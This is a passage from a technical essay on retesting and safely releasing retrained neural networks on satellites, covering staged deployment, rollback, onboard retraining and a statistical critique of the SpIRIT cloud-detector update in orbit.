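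The safety cage needs the least rechecking because engineers verified it without relying on the network. ECSS still advises designers to consider how a later update might affect it. In the earlier rendezvous example, the software accepts a distance estimate within 3 metres of its prediction, a limit based partly on the network's usual error. If the new network's error variance is 1.64 m² instead of 0.64 m² and nothing else changes, the same limit rejects about 1 in 30 good estimates instead of 1 in 370. The spacecraft would stay safe but might keep interrupting its approach. BetterNet, the watchdog on the AFRL CubeSat, depends more heavily on the network because its predictions use the network's internal values. After retraining, those values could mean something else, so engineers would have to fit the watchdog again.

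For a network that steers the spacecraft, a sound safety cage can keep much of the safety evidence valid after an update. A cage does little for a cloud filter, so the filter's team has to rely on its data records and new tests.

### From change request to release

In NASA's *Systems Engineering in Phase E*, the agency's guidance for missions already in operation, engineers handle a new or altered requirement as a request to change an approved baseline. A team could assess a weight update in the same way:

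1. Identify the new version and everything that produced it.
2. State the reason for the update.
3. List the requirements and interfaces it could affect.
4. Repeat the tests that support those requirements.
5. Check the safety cage's assumptions against the new network.
6. Release the update in stages.
7. Monitor the results.
8. Keep a tested way back.

The version record should include a checksum of the weights file, the training data and random seed, the compression settings, and the versions of the software that runs before and after the network. The Moon-tracking satellite's best and worst runs used the same weights, so a record of the weights alone would not distinguish the two configurations.

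Stating the reason for a weight update before making it can prevent an unnecessary one. The same satellite's average error was 168 pixels in the last run before the team retrained its network and 200 pixels in the first run afterwards. The control gain was wrong, and better weights could not have corrected it.

The reason for changing the weights may also invalidate old evidence, even before anyone changes them. NASA lists flight experience, faults in flight and new mission goals as reasons requirements change. If a camera has darkened, images from before launch no longer represent what it records, and if a thruster has failed, the assumptions of the docking proofs no longer hold. If users now want to keep images of smoke, engineers have to change the requirement and perhaps the labels of the old test images.

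The Würzburg satellite InnoCube shows why the list should include interfaces. According to *LeLaR*, the original network had six outputs, three for the reaction wheels and three for the magnetic coils that keep the wheels from building up too much speed. In the first tests in orbit, the wheel part performed well enough alone, so the team retrained only that part for the tighter safety limits and uploaded it. The new network had three outputs and no longer controlled the coils. Anyone assessing such an update has to establish what now limits the build-up of wheel speed, or whether the manoeuvres are too short for it to matter. InnoCube's experiments could last at most 15 minutes.

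#### Which tests to repeat

For many networks, repeating every software test takes less effort than deciding which to omit. The Φ-sat-1 filter takes 325 milliseconds per image, so a copy of its flight chip could process all 43,092 images of the original data set in just under four hours. The team should compare the old and new answers image by image, as it should after compression, and not just compare the two accuracy figures.

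Tests that need people or flight hardware are more expensive. The AFRL CubeSat team, for example, ran thousands of simple simulations but fewer than 20 tests with flight hardware. Knowing what an update can affect helps most in deciding which of the expensive tests to repeat. NASA recommends matching the realism of a simulation to the change, such as using a detailed simulation when pressure or temperature changes during the operation. An update to a network that fires thrusters also needs a detailed simulation.

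NASA also lets managers reduce or waive a complete traceability analysis during operations, because most changes at that stage meet a clearly demonstrated need. This is reasonable for the two-line snow patch but risky for a retrained network, because a clear need for the update does not limit its side effects. NASA's suggestion to run a large change as a new project alongside the mission is a better model for category B networks.

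Before release, a control board or the operations manager examines the test results and decides whether the mission is ready. Timing also matters, because an update shortly before a critical manoeuvre leaves little time to find a problem.

### Shadow, canary and blue-green deployment

ECSS warns against replacing a network all at once, because the new version may perform worse or lock up the system. It describes three ways to release an update gradually, all taken from conventional software.

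In shadow deployment, the new network runs beside the old one, and the satellite acts only on the old network's output. This works well for a cloud filter because the only possible answers are "cloudy" and "clear", so when the two versions disagree, exactly one is right. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 1,000 images. If people on the ground label those 30 and find the new filter right on 20, it has made 10 fewer errors than the old one, and nobody had to label the other 970. But the comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, such as discarding the same clear images of a salt flat. The satellite also needs enough power, memory and processor time to run both.

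Shadow deployment provides weaker evidence about a controller, because the new network's commands are never carried out. Suppose a new Moon-tracking controller has the mistaken gain of 2, while the old one has a gain of 0.5. Engineers could see from the records that the new controller commands turns four times as large, but they would not see the growing swings those turns would cause, because the old controller is still steering and keeps correcting the error. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* raises the same objection to ground tests that use recorded data. A new controller therefore needs closed-loop tests before it takes over.

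In canary deployment, the new network handles a small share of cases, and operators increase the share if the results are good. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are clear. A faulty cloud filter that receives 5% of the images could discard about 15 clear ones, compared with all 300 in a full replacement.

Limiting an updated network to a share of manoeuvres gives less protection than limiting it to a share of images, because one bad manoeuvre can end the mission. Operators can begin with small turns, a full battery and a conventional controller on standby. Success under these conditions is only weak evidence that the network can handle large turns, so each stage should give it harder manoeuvres as well as more of them. An operator with many similar satellites can also try the update on one of them first.

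Blue-green deployment usually means keeping two complete versions of a system installed and switching all the work from one to the other. ECSS instead uses the term for a router that sends each kind of input to whichever network handles it better. For example, the old cloud filter might process forest images and the new one polar images. If the router uses the satellite's position and the date, engineers can write and check it as conventional code. If it has to recognise snow in the image, it may need its own network, which the team would also have to test.

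### Monitoring and the way back

Once the new filter is in control, the old one can keep running for a while without its outputs being used, so that operators notice if the two filters' outputs begin to differ more often. ECSS recommends planning what to record early in the design, because storage and transmission use a lot of resources. It suggests recording invalid outputs, the distribution of the inputs and how close the outputs come to the cage's limits. For example, a rise in a controller's largest commands from 60% to 95% of the permitted torque would warn operators before the cage intervenes.

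ECSS also advises keeping the original network and stable earlier versions, as well as the compressed version in use. Lupu and colleagues describe several ways the Moon-tracking satellite can return to earlier software and files. Its flight computer starts from a read-only "golden image" of the basic software after every power reset. Operators can upload a second, changeable image, and if that fails, the computer returns to the golden one at the next start. The payload computer keeps a snapshot of its files from launch, which a separate microcontroller can restore.

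These measures work well against software that crashes, but a filter may discard clear images without a technical fault. The team therefore has to decide in advance which results will make it restore the old weights. It also has to restore the matching settings, because the old weights may not work with a new decision threshold or new image processing.

Restoring the old weights may no longer be safe. If the team retrained a controller because a thruster had failed, the launch weights would bring back a controller that needs that thruster. The fallback should then be a conventional controller that works without the failed thruster. Restoring the old weights also cannot recover images that the satellite has already deleted, which is a good reason to save all images during the first stages of a release.

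### Retraining on the ground or on board

A satellite can also retrain its network on board. ECSS considers this generally unsuitable for space systems, except for rather simple networks, for three reasons. Training needs a special computing environment. The team may have to transfer large amounts of data to the ground to check that the new network still does everything the old one did. And a system that selects its own observations could favour those that improve its measured performance over those the mission needs. For example, a satellite rewarded for confident cloud detection might keep photographing open ocean, where clouds are easy to recognise. ECSS prefers sending additional data to the ground, at reduced resolution if necessary, and retraining there with better computers and diagnostic tools.

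The handbook, published in November 2024, treated onboard training as unlikely in the near future and did not cover its data problems. Less than nine months later, Lupu and colleagues trained their network on board. They sent up 172 KB of labels instead of 6.5 MB of weights, nearly 40 times less data. The smaller upload is a strong argument for onboard training when the uplink is slow and the images are already on the satellite.

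But the ground team then has no copy of the new weights to test. It could rehearse the training with the same images and labels, but ECSS warns that the same process can produce a different network each time. A successful rehearsal is evidence that the training method works, but the weights on board could still be bad.

Combining the two methods would avoid most of this problem. The satellite could train the network and send the weights to the ground over the downlink, which is usually faster than the uplink. Engineers could run the full set of tests there, then send a short command to activate the version whose checksum matches the weights they tested. They would not have to upload the weights.

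Onboard training also puts an extra load on the spacecraft. When Lupu and colleagues tried it on an engineering model, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds. It had passed an earlier power test with a continuous calculation that used more power on average than training, but training caused brief spikes of current that the power system could not supply. The team solved the problem by switching the computer from its 20-watt mode to its 15-watt mode. Teams that retrain on the ground do not have to qualify the satellite for this load.

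### Updates confined to the last layer

A team can reduce the work by changing less of the network. In many classifiers, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, f, and the last layer combines them into a score:

score = w · f + b

Here w is the list of weights in the last layer and b is a constant. If retraining changes only w and b, by Δw and Δb, the score of any image changes by Δw · f + Δb. The size of this change is at most

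‖Δw‖ · ‖f‖ + |Δb|

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. With invented values of 0.1 for ‖Δw‖, 5 for the greatest possible ‖f‖ and 0.05 for |Δb|, the limit is 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Only images whose old score was within 0.55 of the decision threshold can change class. If the threshold is a score of zero, which corresponds to a 50% probability of cloud, these are the images to which the old filter gave a probability between about 37% and 63%.

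The old test results determine the range of possible new ones. Suppose the filter discarded 15 of 300 clear images in its original test. Twenty of the 300 scored within 0.55 of the threshold, and the filter kept 12 of these and discarded 8. An update within the limit can change only those 20 decisions, so the new filter will discard between 7 and 27 clear images in the same test. If the requirement allows 30, the team knows before running the new filter that it will pass.

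The calculation holds only if the earlier layers stay exactly the same, including the stored averages in any normalisation layers and the rounding for the flight chip. ‖f‖ must also stay at or below 5 for every image in orbit, not just the test images. If strong glare raised ‖f‖ to 12, the score could change by 1.25. Engineers can calculate a guaranteed maximum for ‖f‖ with interval arithmetic, though it may be far too high to be useful. They could also design the network to scale f down whenever its length exceeds 5.

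Even when both conditions hold, the bound shows only which decisions can change, not whether they are correct. An image outside the range keeps its old class, even if the old filter got it wrong. Inside the range, the update may correct some errors and introduce others. The bound also does not measure how often images in orbit fall inside the range, and that frequency may have changed since the test.

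The updates that are easiest to check may be too small to correct confident mistakes. The Φ-sat-1 filter gave a partly frozen Aral Sea scene a 99% probability of being cloudy, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. An update that changes scores by at most 0.55 cannot correct that error. Correcting it would require a limit of at least 4.6, and any image with an old probability between 1% and 99% might then change class. The bound is therefore most useful for fine adjustments, and a team that has to correct confident mistakes should expect to repeat nearly all its tests.

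For a controller, a similar calculation gives an upper limit on the change in each command, but small changes can add up. An extra force of 0.05 newtons in one direction for 100 seconds would change the speed of a 12 kg spacecraft by 0.42 metres per second if nothing corrected it. Engineers therefore still have to simulate the manoeuvre or rely on a proof with enough margin.

### Updates in orbit since 2021

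Mateo-Garcia and colleagues presented their update as the first of its kind. Their flood-mapping payload, WorldFloods, launched on a D-Orbit spacecraft on 30 June 2021. They had trained its networks on Sentinel-2 images with a resolution of 10 metres, but the spacecraft's camera was uncalibrated, resembled a webcam and had a resolution of about 1 kilometre. On that camera's images, the network produced mostly random noise.

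The team first tried to avoid labelling new images. They adjusted the colours to match Sentinel-2 and retrained the network on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the camera's resolution, but neither worked well enough. They then downloaded four of the camera's images, marked land, water and cloud by hand, and trained new networks on them. They tested each image with a network trained on the other three. The new networks did about as well on the camera's images as the earlier ones had on Sentinel-2, or better.

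For the update, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues chose a small convolutional network, partly because uploads had to stay under 500 KB. With the new weights, the satellite produced a water map that was good overall but falsely showed water in a corner darkened by the lens. This is convincing evidence that a team can adapt a network to an unfamiliar camera after launch. However, training with one image left out at a time produces four networks with different weights. Their average result describes the training method more than any one network, so a team still has to test the exact weights it sends.

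They tested the software on their own computers, then on a "flatsat", a ground copy of the satellite's computing hardware, and finally in orbit. When a one-layer network processed the same preloaded image on the flatsat and the satellite, the two maps agreed on more than 99.99% of their area. This is evidence that the flatsat represents the satellite well, and it remains useful when the weights change. After every update, a team has to check both that the network gives the same output on the satellite as on the ground and that the new weights recognise water, which only labelled images can show.

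Companies now advertise much faster updates. *Syntiant and Novi Space Successfully Demonstrate Low-Power AI Inference in Orbit* (donmcgee, 2026) reports that two companies can retrain and replace object-detection networks on a commercial satellite in less than 24 hours. The article gives the example of switching from detecting ships to tracking vehicles. Such a switch changes the requirement, the data and the network together, so little of the old evidence about accuracy would apply. A day is enough to repeat automated tests on existing images, but the article does not describe what the companies test before a release.

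### How much requalification is enough

Published guidance is more consistent on the procedure than on the amount of testing. Wang wants operators to treat each update as an auditable item, release it in stages with a way to restore the previous version, and not let networks adapt freely in orbit. Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of computing in orbit, that individual tools for updating and restoring software already exist, but missions lack a common way to manage versions of their networks. Neither gives a rule for how many tests a team can safely leave out.

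How much must be tested again depends largely on whether an update does harm only on the kinds of input it was meant to improve. If retraining a filter to recognise fog over salt flats harms only its decisions about fog and salt flats, a short test of these scenes is enough. If it also harms decisions about forests, the team has to test everything again. The evidence so far favours wider testing, because when Kresse and colleagues retrained controllers to correct specific failures, the commands changed in at least 48% of states.

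Researchers could retrain a cloud filter 100 times for realistic reasons, such as a darker camera, a new kind of scene or a corrected label, and run the full set of tests on every version to see how many of the failures a shorter set would have missed. This would not require a satellite, and with the Φ-sat-1 images it would take about 16 days on one copy of the flight chip. The same comparison for controllers would also need closed-loop tests with flight hardware, which would take much longer.

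The people responsible for the mission would still have to use these results to decide what rate of missed harmful updates is acceptable. Missing one in 50 may be acceptable for a category D filter with a tested way to revert, but hardly for a category B controller. Until such measurements exist, the safest rule is to repeat every automated test after retraining, and to skip the more demanding ones only when a calculated limit shows that the update cannot affect their results.

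## How much evidence an in-orbit update can provide

A team can repeat its tests after retraining only if it has the new weights and enough suitable images on the ground. The operators of SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite, had neither when they retrained its cloud detector in orbit. On the 20 images they could check, correct decisions rose from 2 to 19. These images came from the real camera, which substitutes often imitate badly, but sceptics can object that 20 images are too few to prove much. The result does support a requirement, but not the one a system engineer would most want.

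### Labels from weather records

SpIRIT launched on 1 December 2023 and was still working more than two years later, according to *CubeSats Reach the Millisecond X-Ray Domain* (2026). *SpIRIT Mission* (2024) reported that the cloud detector had worked on a small number of images and that retraining experiments were under way. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, by Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, describes later work on the detector, a network with about 2.5 million weights. Before launch, the team trained it on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, treating a tile as cloudy if cloud covered more than 20% of it.

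The team collected 128 usable images in orbit, and the network did little better than chance on them. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cloudy image higher than a randomly chosen clear one, was 0.555, where chance gives 0.5. The published figures are not fully consistent. The team counts 95 cloudy and 33 clear images, but no whole number of images out of 95 gives the reported 18.5% detection rate for cloudy images. All the published rates fit 65 cloudy and 33 clear images, so the calculation may have left out 30 cloudy ones.

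SpIRIT could send only about 1 MB a day, so a full image of 6 to 7 MB would have taken about a week to download. This made the usual remedy of downloading images, labelling them and retraining on the ground impractical. The team instead labelled most of the images without seeing them. The satellite sent the time, the position and the network's score for each image, and the team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that position in a weather archive. If the average was above 20%, they labelled the image "cloudy". If the 36 values varied widely, a person looked at a thumbnail instead. In total, 101 labels came from weather data and 27 from people.

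The team then chose the ten images on which the network and the weather data disagreed most. All ten were clear, but the network had classified them as cloudy, using a decision threshold that the team had adjusted beforehand. The team sent the labels to the satellite, which retrained the network's last layer in five passes over the images. The earlier in-flight training that ESA Φ-lab reported had used images prepared on Earth.

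SpIRIT could process 20 images per run. After the first run with the new weights, faults on the spacecraft forced the team to end the mission. The other 98 images would have needed five more runs.

### Three clear images

The retraining did not use the 20 audit images. The last row of the table shows a program that answers "cloudy" for every image.

| Detector | Cloudy images right, of 17 | Clear images right, of 3 | F1 score for cloudy images | AUC |
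|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.284 |
| Before, with adjusted threshold | 7 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.284 |
| After the update | 17 | 2 | 0.971 | 0.794 |
| Always "cloudy" | 17 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.5 |

The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. At least 17 decisions changed from wrong to right, and at most one changed from right to wrong. If the two networks were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 audits.

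But the updated network beats the program that always answers "cloudy" by only two images, both clear. It recognised two of the three clear images, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of clear images it recognises runs from about 9% to 99%. The evidence on cloudy images is better but still weak. A network that misses 16% of cloudy images would get 17 in a row right about one time in 20, so the audit cannot exclude a miss rate that high.

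The 0.510 rise in AUC is also less impressive than it looks, because the old network happened to do much worse on these 20 images than on the larger set. Measured from its AUC of 0.555 on the larger set, the rise would be 0.239, less than half as much. Joukhadar and colleagues resampled the 20 results to see how much the AUC depends on individual images, and got ranges of 0 to 0.765 before the update and 0.412 to 1 after it. They advise caution for the same reason.

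The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because 16 of the 20 came from weather data. In the one remaining error, the new network gave a probability of 1.000 that an image was cloudy, while the archive showed 0.4% cloud. With an average that low, the 36 values cannot have varied enough to require a thumbnail check, so nobody looked at the image. The network may have been confidently wrong, or the image may have had a clear centre and cloudy edges. The 36 points cover a square about 220 km from north to south, while a full image spans nearly 500 km on its shorter side, based on the camera details in *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (Ortiz del Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2024).

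### Higher scores after training on clear images

After the update, the network's probability of cloud for one cloudy image rose from 0.456 to 1.000, and all 17 cloudy images were classified correctly. One would expect the update to lower the network's scores, because all ten training labels were "clear". Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain this result.

A simplified calculation shows why it is odd. Let f₁ be the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for a clear training image, p the network's probability that this image is cloudy, and η the size of the training step. One step changes the score of another image, with numbers f₂, by

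−η · p · (f₁ · f₂ + 1)

The score rises only if f₁ · f₂ is below −1, which means the earlier layers represent the two images in nearly opposite ways. The formula is only a guide because the team used a training method that rescales each step.

There are at least three possible causes. The earlier layers may have represented clear and cloudy images as opposites, so that lowering the scores of one group raised those of the other and the update worked as intended. The stored averages in the network's normalisation layers may have shifted during training, although the team intended to change only the last layer. Or the software may have reversed the labels. That would raise most scores, and the updated network did classify 18 of the 20 images as cloudy, but it would not easily explain why one clear image's score fell from 0.552 to 0.324.

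An engineer deciding whether to keep the update needs to know whether the labels were reversed, because if they were, further training would push the network towards classifying every image as cloudy. The team could look for the cause on the ground by using the same program to train a copy of the old network on ten clear images, then checking whether its scores for cloudy images rise.

### Smaller updates and the tests they need

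At 4 bytes each, 2.5 million weights take up 10 MB. SpIRIT could receive about 100 KB a day, shared with other instruments, so sending all the weights would have taken at least 100 days.

Other satellites have very different links. *AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (Ekelund, Vinuesa and colleagues, 2024) gives an uplink of 2 kilobits per second for NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, enough for 225 KB to 1.2 MB per contact. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured average of about 12 megabits per second on a working satellite, which could receive SpIRIT's 10 MB in seven seconds. A transfer can also take much longer than the nominal rate suggests. *Quantority* (Kondrateva, Dietzel and Scheuermann) simulated sending a network of 15 million weights at 500 kilobits per second. The weights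 alone should take 16 minutes, but with short contacts, long gaps and an acknowledgement for every small packet, the transfer took 53 hours.

Engineers can shrink an update in several ways. The table shows them for a network of SpIRIT's size, assuming that the last layer has 1,024 inputs, as in the standard version of this design.

| What the ground sends | Size | Days at 100 KB a day | What the team has to test |
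|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 32 bits each | 10 MB | 100 | The whole network |
| All weights, 8 bits each | 2.5 MB | 25 | The whole network, with rounded weights |
| A low-rank update, five times smaller | 2 MB | 20 | The whole network, after merging |
| The last layer only | 4 KB | 0.04 | Every decision the change could reverse |
| Ten labels | Under 1 KB | Under 0.01 | Weights that exist only on the satellite |

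Rounding is the easiest method to test. Ekelund and colleagues multiplied each weight by 100, rounded it down and stored it as a whole number between −127 and 127, so a weight of 2 is stored as 127, which represents 1.27. This cut the upload time for their network, which recognises regions of space around the Earth, from four hours to one, and changed its accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. Because the rounding always gives the same result, the ground team can test exactly the weights the satellite will use.

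They also tried a far smaller network that takes three minutes to send. Its four versions differed only in the random seed, but two reached 95% accuracy, about the same as the original, and the other two reached only 90%. A team that changes to a smaller network therefore has to test the version it sends rather than rely on the average accuracy of several.

A low-rank update stores the change to a layer as two narrow tables of numbers, which are multiplied to give the full change. For a layer with 100 × 100 weights, tables of 100 × 4 and 4 × 100 contain 800 numbers instead of 10,000. In ground tests with one type of network, Zhang and colleagues cut uploads by a factor of 3.6 to 5.8 and got higher accuracy than by retraining all the weights. The largest of these reductions would save about a third of a second on their own satellite's fast link and more than five days on SpIRIT's. But the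 800 numbers can change all 10,000 weights, so a smaller upload does not justify a shorter test.

Changing only the last layer can limit how many decisions an update reverses, provided that the change is small. SpIRIT's change was not small, since it raised the probability for the cloudy image from 0.456 to 1.000. That is an increase of more than 7 in log-odds, a scale on which zero means a 50% probability.

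Some methods also create networks that nobody intended to use for long. In *Parameter Prioritization for Efficient Transmission of Neural Networks in Small Satellite Applications*, Kondrateva, Dietzel and colleagues (2023) send the largest weights first. The satellite uses the incomplete network immediately, with zeros in place of the missing weights, so it runs a different network after each batch. In the simulations in *Quantority*, one earlier method had an accuracy after the first contact of either about 85% or 10%, the level of guessing, depending on which data had arrived. In the newer method, Kondrateva and colleagues add one bit to each transmission that sets whether the satellite uses the new weights or only stores them. The ground team can then test chosen stages in advance and activate only those.

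None of these methods makes it practical to update very large networks over a slow link. Li and colleagues warn that links of a few kilobits per second cannot carry gigabyte-sized updates, even if operators send only the differences. Sending a gigabyte at SpIRIT's rate would take 27 years.

### Images needed for an error limit

The 1.2% limit that Giuffrida and colleagues report for the Φ-sat-1 filter, read strictly as a limit on the share of clear images lost, can serve as an example, since Joukhadar and colleagues state no required error rate for SpIRIT. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent clear images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.2%, a team needs enough error-free images to bring this chance down to 5% for p = 0.012. It needs more images if the test allows the filter any errors.

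| Limit on clear images lost | Clear images needed with no errors | Clear images needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1.2% | 249 | 394 |

SpIRIT's audit had three. The early end of the mission was not the main reason, because only 23 of the 118 images outside the training set were clear. Even with a perfect score on all 23, a loss rate as high as 12% would still have been possible.

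The numbers in the table are also minimums. A filter that loses 0.6% of clear images loses half the share the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 249 clear images without an error. The team would need about 2,100 clear images, and would have to allow up to 17 errors, to give such a filter a 90% chance of passing.

Φ-sat-1 also had to be at least 85% accurate. With 19 of 20 images right, the 95% lower limit for SpIRIT's accuracy is 78%, so the audit doesn't show that SpIRIT meets this requirement either. With 20 of 20 right, the limit would have been 86%, just high enough. But 17 of the 20 images were cloudy, so the program that always answers "cloudy" is also 85% accurate. Since that program meets the requirement, the requirement is of no use to anyone who wants the clear images.

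The audit does support a requirement that operators be able to change the network's behaviour after launch over a link of 100 KB a day, because one working example is good evidence that they can. An audit of 20 images can also catch a disastrous update before the satellite relies on it. If the new network missed half of all cloudy images, the 17 cloudy images in the audit would almost certainly reveal it. But the three clear images would have only a 27% chance of revealing a network that lost 10% of clear images.

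Whether that is enough depends on the use. SpIRIT's detector labelled images to help the team decide which to download, so a wrong answer usually did little harm. A network that steers a satellite needs stronger evidence, since 20 successful turns out of 20 would still allow a failure rate of 14%. The uplink is less often the obstacle for these networks, because they can be small. The network file on InnoCube is about 105 kB, according to *LeLaR*, and the satellite can store several and load any of them on command. The limit on the evidence is instead the number of manoeuvres that operators have time to fly.

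### Replay on the ground and shadow deployment

A ground copy of the satellite's computer can process thousands of images in the time SpIRIT needed for 20, and the flatsat that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues used gave almost the same output as their satellite. However, the right test images are hard to find. SpIRIT's detector was trained on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles but did little better than guessing in orbit. Running such tiles through the updated network would show whether the update had damaged what the network could already do, but not whether the network now worked with SpIRIT's camera.

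SpIRIT's team could have obtained better evidence without downloading images. When an update changes only the last layer, the network's answer depends on the image only through the 1,024 numbers that the earlier layers produce. The team could have downloaded these numbers for all 128 images in about half a day, since they take up only about 0.5 MB. The engineers could then have repeated the ten-label update on the ground, calculated every image's new score and sent up the 4 KB of new weights. They could have audited the remaining 98 images even after losing the spacecraft, and checked whether the last layer's inputs for clear and cloudy images were opposites. This works only if the earlier layers stay fixed, so the satellite should also send a checksum of the complete network.

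SpIRIT also needs that checksum because its software could overwrite retrained weights. Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues describe a program that checks the payload's important files every 60 seconds and restores from backup any whose checksum has changed. If the weights are on its list and nobody updates the stored checksum after retraining, the program will treat the new weights as radiation damage and restore the old ones, and an audit could then test the wrong network.

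Shadow deployment could supply the missing images over time. But people have to label every image on which the old and new networks disagree. On SpIRIT, the networks disagreed on at least 17 of 20 images because the old one was nearly always wrong. The method would reduce labelling only for later updates, once the network already in use was fairly accurate.

Collecting 249 clear images would also have taken a long time. About a quarter of SpIRIT's images were clear, so the team would have needed some 970 images, or 49 runs. The first seven runs, which produced 128 images, had taken several weeks. Using weather records to pick scenes that were probably clear would have reduced the number of runs to about 13, but the sample would then have favoured wide areas of cloudless sky over the patchy scenes where mistakes are more likely.

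People would then have to label the images. Joukhadar and colleagues give a thumbnail size of about 500 kB, so 249 thumbnails would fill the downlink for four months. Earlier in the mission, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues used 2 kB thumbnails to check whether the camera had taken a usable picture. At that size, all 249 could be sent within half a day. Engineers could test on the ground whether such small thumbnails are good enough for labelling cloud by having people label the same Sentinel-2 images at both sizes and counting how often the labels differ.
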